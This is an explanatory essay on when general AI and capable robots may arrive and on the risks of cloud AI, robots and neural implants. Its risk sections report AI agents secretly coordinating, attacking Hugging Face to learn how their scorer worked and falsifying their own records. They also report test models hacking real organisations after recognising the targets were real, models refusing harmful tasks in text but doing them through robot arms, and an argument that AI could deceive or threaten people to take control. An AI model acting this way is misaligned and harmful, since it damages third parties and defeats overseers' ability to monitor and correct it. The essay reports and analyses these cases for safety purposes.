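Cloud-hosted AI can copy itself in seconds, but only onto computers that already exist. People build the data centers, connect them to the power grid and replace parts that fail. AI can design a better cooling system or plan the construction schedule, but an electrician still has to install the wiring. Until robots can do such work, cloud-hosted AI that has filled the available chips can spread only as fast as people build more data centers.

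The robot route also depends on data centers. A robot that calls on a general model such as Astra uses data center chips whenever it decides what to do, so a million such robots would compete with office software for the same computers. Small models that run on the robot avoid this, but companies still train them in data centers.

Robots also need people to build, approve and, in some cases, supervise them. One participant in the discussion published by Asterisk points out that Waymo's self-driving taxis basically work, but the company will need years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval. Hindustan Times reports that some companies pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of semi-autonomous delivery vehicles. If one worker can oversee ten vehicles (an illustrative figure), a fleet of a million would need 100,000 workers on every shift.

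## What forecasts assume about bodies

Robots spread more slowly than software, so forecasters who count physical work as part of general AI should expect it later than those who don't. Current forecasts differ in this way, but they differ much more on how fast software will improve.

### Two questions, one with a robot

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of volunteer forecasters, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the first "weakly general" system and November 8, 2030 for the first "general" one. Nearly 2,000 people had answered each question.

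An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and a prediction market's copy of the stronger one, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, give the criteria in full:

| Ability | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
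| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret, and a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
| Computer skills | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with less than 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
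| Physical skills | None | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent |

In both questions a single system has to do everything, so a collection of specialized programs wouldn't count.

The gap of three years and two months between the medians is closer to an upper limit on the delay that forecasters expect from robotics than to an estimate of it, because the other criteria become harder too. A typical college graduate could easily meet the weaker set, whereas the stronger set only has to be possible for some people. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest part of the weaker question because it is the only part with an opponent. If so, the stronger question's longer test, with pictures, sound and hostile judges, could explain much of the gap without any robot.

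The model car is also an odd measure of robotics. It requires precision over a long sequence of steps, which is where Astra has been weakest, but one successful demonstration is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the kit takes 200 steps and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time. The robot would finish less than 2% of its attempts, which would make it useless in a factory, but a developer willing to buy about 57 kits could expect one finished car.

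The forecast dates are unstable. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the stronger question, which requires a robot, had a median of April 2030 in a copy from around February 2025. By July 2026 its median was later, at October 2032, while the weaker question's was late August 2028. Over the next three months, the stronger question's date became almost two years earlier and the weaker question's about one year earlier, so the gap shrank from just over four years to just over three. Astra's robot results appeared in those months and may have contributed, but the gap would also have narrowed if forecasters had simply expected all AI progress to speed up.

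On a third question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. That would be around January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for a system that can assemble the car. These dates are only roughly comparable because the medians come from different groups, and only 357 people answered the third question. Still, many forecasters seem to think superintelligence doesn't require the ability to handle physical objects.

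### A later date without a body

Forecasters can give late dates for AGI even when the definition leaves out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which excludes surgery and plumbing. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave a date of 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 2047.

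These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical panelist considered 80% likely. Someone who holds both views gives AGI by 2050 a probability of only

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

The panel's forecast was about 20 years later than Metaculus's, even though only the Metaculus definition requires a robot. The main reason is probably the word "every" in the panel's definition. A system could pass all the Metaculus tests within a few days, but to meet the panel's definition it would have to match excellent accountants, managers and teachers at work that takes months and that no program can check. The two groups of forecasters also differ, and the panel answered before Astra's release.

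The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a similar standard but reaches a much earlier date. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Neither this milestone nor the institute's requires a body, so robotics can't explain the 20-year difference, most of which must come from different expectations about software.

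### Coders first, robots later

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its milestones come in this order:

| Milestone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|
| AI does the work of the best programmers, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for all the cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
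| AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task | December 2027 |
| AI begins to transform the wider economy | Mid-2028 |
| A robot economy has made most human work obsolete | 2029 |

*AI 2027* splits into two endings after October 2027, and the last four rows come from the one in which the company doesn't slow down. The order follows from the idea that AI research is software work, so AI can speed up its own improvement before it has changed much else. In the scenario's October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

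Later updates from the project keep this order but change the dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In July, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and assumed it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

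By November the project's forecasters all thought that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of reaching this milestone in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and says he thinks some people are overreacting. Both forecasts are about work that AI can do on a computer, and neither depends on progress in robotics.

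Forecasters disagree much more about the lag between this software and a robot economy. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy arrives only about a year after AI surpasses people at every cognitive task. Forethought also expects physical automation to start later and go more slowly than cognitive automation, partly because physical tasks are more varied and leave fewer records to learn from. It estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to do the same.

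Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year. One of the calculations behind this estimate uses US manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its factories and machines. If all that output became more factories and machines, the stock would double in roughly two years, and Forethought thinks better management by AI could bring this down to one. AI Frontiers reports a similar result from data on US industry, but the two estimates are not independent, because Damon Binder, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, is one of the people Forethought credits with suggesting the method.

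In the debate published by Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra's opponent expects a much longer lag. He thinks that no humanoid prototype with human abilities is close, and that getting from one to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. Part of this disagreement is about who will manage the expansion. Denain and Rivière's estimates of robot production assume ordinary engineers and managers, who have run many such expansions before, whereas in *AI 2027* a superintelligence is in charge, which has no historical precedent.

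### The weak-link argument

If the lag is long, general software might change the economy less than its abilities suggest. For example, AI could make a new house's drawings, accounts and permit applications almost free, but the builder would still need as many hours from bricklayers and electricians. If the paperwork used to be half the cost, the same budget would now pay for about two houses instead of one, however good the software became. Tasks that limit output in this way are called weak links.

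Let *s* be the share of costs that goes to tasks software can do, *A* the factor by which those tasks become more productive, and *B* the factor for physical tasks. If production needs both kinds of task and they are hard to substitute for each other, a simple formula for total output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{A} + \dfrac{1-s}{B}}$$

With costs split evenly (*s* = 0.5), this gives:

| Software tasks | Physical tasks | Total output |
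|---|---|---|
| 100 times as productive | Unchanged | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 100 times as productive | Twice as productive | 3.9 times |
| 100 times as productive | 10 times as productive | 18 times |

The result depends heavily on how easily one kind of output can replace the other. Under another common assumption in economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, total output would be

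$$Y = A^{s}B^{1-s}$$

and the first row would show a tenfold increase instead of a twofold one. The first formula seems closer to the truth for necessities, because no amount of cheap legal advice makes up for a shortage of housing. It may be too pessimistic about entertainment or education, where people could switch to software more easily.

Research is also limited by its slowest steps. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed, the equivalent of 15 million researchers. They speed up progress on algorithms only about 50-fold because they have to share the computers they use for experiments. Physical experiments can be slower still. Even if an AI designed a drug in an afternoon, a trial might still have to follow patients for two years.

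Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks on AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Someone who takes both seriously will expect gradual change over decades. *AI 2027* rejects the first kind, arguing that smarter researchers use computers more efficiently. Even if that is right, the bottlenecks on automation could delay the robot economy by many years.

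Some Metaculus forecasts also fit the weak-link argument. Forecasters expect the world economy to grow by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That would be extraordinarily fast by normal standards, but nowhere near the 100% a year implied by an economy that doubles annually. (Only 35 people answered, so this is a small sample.)

### The reply: software would work on the weak link

The best reply is that the formula is right but physical work would not stay unchanged. Forethought imagines workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI can watch what they do and advise them in real time. It estimates that physical output would rise tenfold, because individual workers would become about twice as productive, better organization would make firms about three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would roughly double the workforce. In the table, a tenfold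 gain in physical work with no new robots raises total output from about 2 times to about 18 times.

A tenfold gain is probably too optimistic. Forethought bases the first two factors on the gap between average workers or firms and the best ones, but the best firms tend to employ the best workers, so multiplying the factors may count some of the advantage twice. A leading firm may have newer machines or a better location, which advice can't supply. Many workers would also object to constant monitoring. But even a doubling of physical productivity would nearly double total output.

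The formula also shows why companies would want to improve physical work. Once software tasks are 100 times as productive, doubling their productivity again adds only about 0.5% to total output, while doubling physical productivity adds almost 100%. Investors would have a strong reason to move money from office software into robots, and AI researchers could work on robot control, simulation and factory design. Astra's results suggest that better general software does help robots, but wear-testing robot hands and building gear factories would still take time. So the weak-link argument is much stronger as a claim about the first several years after general software arrives than as a claim that the economy will never change dramatically.

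### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts about software have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

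AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did no better. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally. The leaders of AI companies expected progress slightly too early. What they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

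This record is a good reason to doubt the LEAP panel's median of 2050. It is much weaker evidence about robots, because the forecasts Todd discusses are mainly about mathematics, programming, revenue and the use of AI at work. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters therefore underestimated what the software could do but not its effect on the economy. Weak links would produce this pattern, but so would the time firms need to adopt any new tool.

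Older forecasts about bodies have a mixed record. In 1999 Moravec expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with roughly the mental abilities of a lizard would do chores such as dusting and taking out the garbage, and that machines would have human intellect by 2040. The robots did not arrive on time. He also expected machines to acquire physical competence before human-level reasoning, but Astra can do expert mathematics while robots still struggle with laundry. His date for human intellect may prove reasonable even though he was wrong about the order in which machines would gain these abilities.

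Kurzweil predicted in the same year that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. That date now falls between the two Metaculus medians, though many researchers thought it far too early at the time. He based his forecasts largely on the growth of computing power, which may be why they have been more accurate for software than for technology that operates inside a body. He predicted that brains would connect to the cloud in the 2030s, and so far only a few dozen people have a Neuralink implant.

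Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has reviewed it every year since. He expected no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any US home before 2026, and neither such a product nor general availability of dexterous robot hands before 2030. Figure's test in 30 homes, in September 2026, is consistent with the first prediction. His robot predictions have been much more accurate than Bank of America's forecast of humanoid shipments in 2026. But "not before" predictions can fail only if something happens early, so a cautious forecaster will usually get them right.

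Progress in using general models to control robots surprised almost everyone. In July, general models failed almost every kitchen task in Anthropic's study when they had to choose the movements themselves, but by the end of September Astra had the highest average on RoboDojo. Even OpenAI had begun the year expecting to build its robots on a video model. Forecasts that treat robot control as a separate problem with its own slow trend may therefore give dates that are too late, although the surprising progress was in control and not in the cost or durability of machines.

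### What to look for by the end of 2028

The clearest sign that software comes first would be an AI company that stops employing human researchers because they no longer help. The claim that bodies can come later would be much stronger if general models also learned to finish most of the jobs in Robots' Last Exam by controlling a robot's body, without robot demonstrations. It would be weaker if models with extensive robot training performed far better than general models on the same robots.

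The view that intelligence needs a body would gain support if models kept saturating benchmarks but still couldn't do ordinary office jobs for months at a time, while otherwise identical models did those jobs better after learning to act through robots. That would suggest that physical experience contributes something general. Failure at office work would not be enough to show this, since poor memory or unreliable training could also cause it.

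Useful evidence on human-machine integration would come from experiments that test people, AI and human-AI teams separately on long, open-ended work. If teams still beat the best AI of 2028 working alone, people would be doing more than authorizing the AI's work. If the teams' advantage disappears first in programming and then in law and management, those fields will be following the pattern of chess, where human-computer teams lost their advantage over computers playing alone.

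If the weak-link argument is right, AI could take over much white-collar work while growth stays close to normal and the wages of electricians and nurses rise relative to those of lawyers. If its critics are right, AI-directed building sites and factories should produce much more per worker, even before many robots arrive, and robot production should accelerate. At the pace of 2026, companies would ship roughly half a million humanoids in 2028. A total well above that, with most of the robots used for productive work, would suggest that better software is already easing the physical limits.

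If a system meets every criterion in the Metaculus questions except assembling the model car, researchers will be able to measure how much longer a robot takes to do that.

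## How the risks differ and grow

If capable software arrives years before capable robots, its risks will arrive first too. Software does harm over networks, so it can reach many organizations within hours. A robot can injure people, but only those near it. People who work closely with an AI can gradually lose skills or privacy without noticing. A robot that takes its instructions from a data center combines the network risks of software with the physical risks of robots.

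### Cloud-hosted AI and its shared flaws

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they have the same weaknesses. Suppose 10,000 clerks each have a 0.1% chance of accepting a particular forged invoice. A forger who sends it to all of them will fool about ten. If 10,000 copies of one model do the same work, the forgery will tend to fool nearly all of them or none, and the forger can find out which by testing a single copy.

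Copies can also work together. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

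The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they couldn't solve. Within hours they had worked out the answers by other means, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had done so. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Together they achieved things none could have achieved alone. Tomašev and colleagues had suggested watching for this as the sign of a "patchwork AGI", although here it appeared only in hacking. The figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on data the company gave them, and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

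OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, the earliest in April, models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

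Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs under similar conditions would produce about 43 break-ins, so a failure that is unlikely in any one run can happen regularly when a company runs enough agents.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that they were real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped. Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that newer models may respond better, though it admits that three incidents are too few to be confident. The misconfiguration explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its targets were real.

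The main protection against such harm is central control. A company can record what its agents do, stop all of them and correct every copy of a model at once. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company also temporarily halted training. No one has this control over models whose weights anyone can download and run.

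A switch also helps only if somebody notices the problem. Anthropic found its April incident in July, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not detected anything. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Many of the runs ended early on July 12 for reasons METR doesn't know, so the end of the attack is not evidence that monitoring worked.

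Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. The attempts to falsify records give some support to this fear, because agents that were better at falsifying them might leave no warning.

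### Robots, force and remote control

Robots injured people long before language models controlled any of them. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths, most of them involving fixed industrial machines. A home robot, by contrast, has to work beside its owner, who has no safety training and may have small children.

A robot can use force only on what is within its reach, and there are still few humanoids, so harm would multiply mainly through a network connection or a shared flaw. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a weakness in several Unitree robots, including humanoids, that let someone nearby take full control of them. An infected robot could in principle have infected others within wireless range. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse at the owners through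 the speakers. Hackers who took over strong humanoids could do much more physical damage than they could with vacuums.

Home robots also carry cameras into bedrooms and bathrooms. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that contractors who labeled images for training had shared private pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet. A remote employee can watch through the cameras of a humanoid such as NEO while it works. Companies also want home recordings as training data, so they have a commercial reason to keep more than the chore requires. ISO's draft standard *Humanoid robot datasets* includes privacy and security requirements.

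In military use, robots are meant to cause harm. Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged in 2022 not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. In 2024 China's army displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model, though Unitree said it did not sell to the military. A manufacturer's pledge therefore does little to limit military use once anyone can buy and modify the robot. Small drones are already one of the main weapons in Ukraine, so this risk doesn't depend on progress with humanoids.

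### Models that refuse in text and comply with an arm

General language models bring their training in refusing dangerous requests with them when they control a robot, but much of it stops working. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five unsafe tasks. One was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary but involved dangerous objects, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only what the model had to do:

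| What the model had to do | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Explain the task to a user in text | 73% |
| Describe its plan in text, as if it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Write code for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Move a simulated gripper, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the gripper with a list of the objects | 18% |

Six of the models controlled a physical robot's gripper in 612 trials and refused 18% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the robot.

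Models sometimes failed to recognize the objects, which was the most common problem on the real robot. Two of them described the doll as a white bag or a bag of food. But recognition failures can't explain the whole drop in refusals, because giving the models a list of the objects made no difference in simulation. In the tests with the burner, the toaster and a lithium battery in water, the models refused 172 of 210 requests when asked in text to write a plan for a robot, but none when they controlled the gripper and had the object list.

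Other failures came after the model had identified the objects correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix the contents in 18 of those. Sun and colleagues conclude that refusal learned in text doesn't reliably carry over to action. Their evidence is strong, though they tested only one wording of each task, and the stabbing task used a doll, so it posed no danger to a person. *SayDo* (2026) extends this kind of test to hazards the robot has just created, such as a spilled laboratory culture.

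Robots' clumsiness currently prevents some of the harm. In an earlier round of the same benchmark, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 harmful tasks it attempted, Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a specialized robot model, completed 6 of 71. This protection will disappear as robots improve, and more of the harmful tasks will succeed unless the models learn to refuse them.

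Clumsiness can also cause harm when the request is innocent. Seven of nine models broke the fragile dish in Artificial Analysis's test, and Laurente-Ticong reports that they included Astra, the top scorer in the main benchmark. A warning doesn't give a model better control of its grip. The test used one simulated object, so it is weak evidence of how often a real robot would break things.

An earlier study found similar problems in everyday situations, such as helping an older person at home. Lindahl (2025) reports that every model failed and that the researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

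### Safety rules for humanoids

Most safety rules assume that a machine is safe once it stops. A factory arm can lock its joints when someone presses the emergency button, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on the person who pressed the button. A robot that depends on a distant model has the same problem if it loses its connection. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that such a robot would probably need a small backup model on board.

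Existing international standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around factories. According to a proposal published by the British trade association MTA, the standards for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to factories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard to fill the gap, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It was still a committee draft in June 2026 and will cover only industrial settings.

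For homes, the relevant document is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which will replace a 2014 version and had reached its final draft by June. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's objection that the revision covers how to identify hazards and assess risks but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow it and sell robots that grip with very different force.

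The trade publication Robot Today says China is the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids. It also finds that the main frameworks now treat cybersecurity as part of physical safety, which makes sense given the flaws in Unitree's robots.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is legally binding, unlike a voluntary standard. It will replace a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-related controls from tampering, and an independent body will have to assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning. The regulation covers machines in general, so humanoid makers will still need detailed standards to show how a walking robot can comply.

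### Lost skills, blame and brain data

When people and AI work as one system, the way they divide the work can cause harm. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In procedures without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the decline. If using AI also contributed, the doctors became worse at a task they would have to do alone whenever the software failed.

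Loss of skill becomes more dangerous as more people use the same assistant, because a single outage could leave thousands of them without help at once, after years with little practice. Hospitals can limit this risk by having doctors work regularly without AI, but they would give up some of its benefit.

Shared work also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A programmer who has to approve more AI-written code than they can read is in a similar position.

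Brain-computer interfaces also raise a privacy problem because they collect neural data, meaning recordings of activity in the nervous system. Decoders can already turn attempted speech into text, and better ones might reveal things the user didn't mean to communicate. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

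In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for strong protection of neural data and advises against using the technology on children except for medical purposes. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on whether governments turn it into law.

Only a few dozen people have a Neuralink implant, so these rules came early, but they don't cover most human-machine integration. A person who tells a chatbot about her health, marriage and finances may reveal more than a headset could detect, but her messages aren't neural data. California's law excludes information inferred from other sources.

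Implants also make people dependent on the manufacturer. Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete devices in their eyes. Attackers could also exploit an implant that receives software updates. Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to submit plans for finding and fixing security flaws. The need for surgery and approval limits how many people such a flaw could affect, but it doesn't limit how many rely on an AI through a screen.

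### Human labor as a check on AI

An AI without bodies depends on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centers, since robots can't yet do most of this work. Some people think it therefore can't take control, because if it turned against people, they could stop it by refusing to work.

Holden Karnofsky replied to this objection in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could earn money and recruit people by paying, deceiving, threatening or persuading them. They wouldn't need bodies of their own as long as enough people did what they asked.

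Recruiting accomplices is risky, however. If each of *n* people who know the plan has an independent chance *r* of reporting it, the probability that nobody does is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If *r* = 1% (an illustrative figure), a plan with 100 accomplices stays secret about 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 almost never does. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could secretly recruit a large workforce that knew its plan. The argument is much weaker if the AI deceives its workers, because an electrician who thinks he is wiring an ordinary data center has nothing to report. Websites where AI agents hire people for errands could make such jobs look normal.

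The July incidents provide a little evidence on both sides. Mythos 5 needed an email address to create an online account, and it first looked for a phone number to get the address. Anthropic reports that it tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed. An ordinary identity check delayed a very capable model, but only until it found a free email provider that didn't block it. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents coordinated for days without recruiting any people, though the attack required no physical work.

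An AI's dependence on human labor also protects people less than it seems to. It gives the AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but rulers have always depended on their subjects' labor, and this has rarely prevented tyranny. Workers can use their labor as a check on power only if they know what is happening, agree to stop working and can afford to. An AI that already managed their wages, news and electricity could make all three harder.

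Widespread robots would end AI's remaining dependence on human labor, particularly if they could also build and repair one another. This check on AI would weaken gradually as robots took over one essential job after another, so it is more useful for giving people time to develop better controls than as a permanent defense. They would have about 50 years if the forecaster in Asterisk's debate is right, but only a few if *AI 2027* is closer to the truth.

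### Whether a body would make AI safer

Kadambi's group argues that giving AI something like an animal's vulnerability would make it more careful. The robot tests don't settle this, because the models in them had no internal states to protect. They do show that connecting a model to a body isn't enough to make it more careful, since every model in Sun and colleagues' simulated tests refused less often once it controlled the robot.

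Stabbing a doll was one exception. Both Claude models agreed every time a user asked about this in text, but models controlling the robot often refused to do it. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5.1 refused all 20 doll trials in the earlier round and wrote that it was unwilling to have "a real robot perform a stabbing motion". Physical action can make a model more cautious when the violence is obvious, even without anything like vulnerability.

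The harder question is what a system does about a cost that it wants to avoid. If it expects a penalty *C* whenever someone detects a mistake, and the chance of detection is *d*, the expected cost of the mistake is

$$d \times C$$

A built-in penalty for mistakes can encourage a system to make fewer of them or to make them harder to detect. OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, so many looked for ways to hide it.

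One argument for embodiment is that an animal can't hide an injury from itself, so pain works even when nobody is watching. This is a real advantage over a score that someone else assigns. But an artificial body's pain would be a sensor reading, and a system that can falsify its own records might learn to falsify that too. A model that runs in a data center also loses little when one robot breaks, because it can continue in another. To make it vulnerable in the way an animal is, engineers would have to prevent it from being copied or restored, which would give it a stronger reason to resist being switched off.

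A body can make AI safer in a simpler way. A robot that runs a small model on board, with no network connection, can do harm in only one place, and people can see what it is doing. But this safety comes from the robot's isolation and would end as soon as its owner connected it to a fleet.
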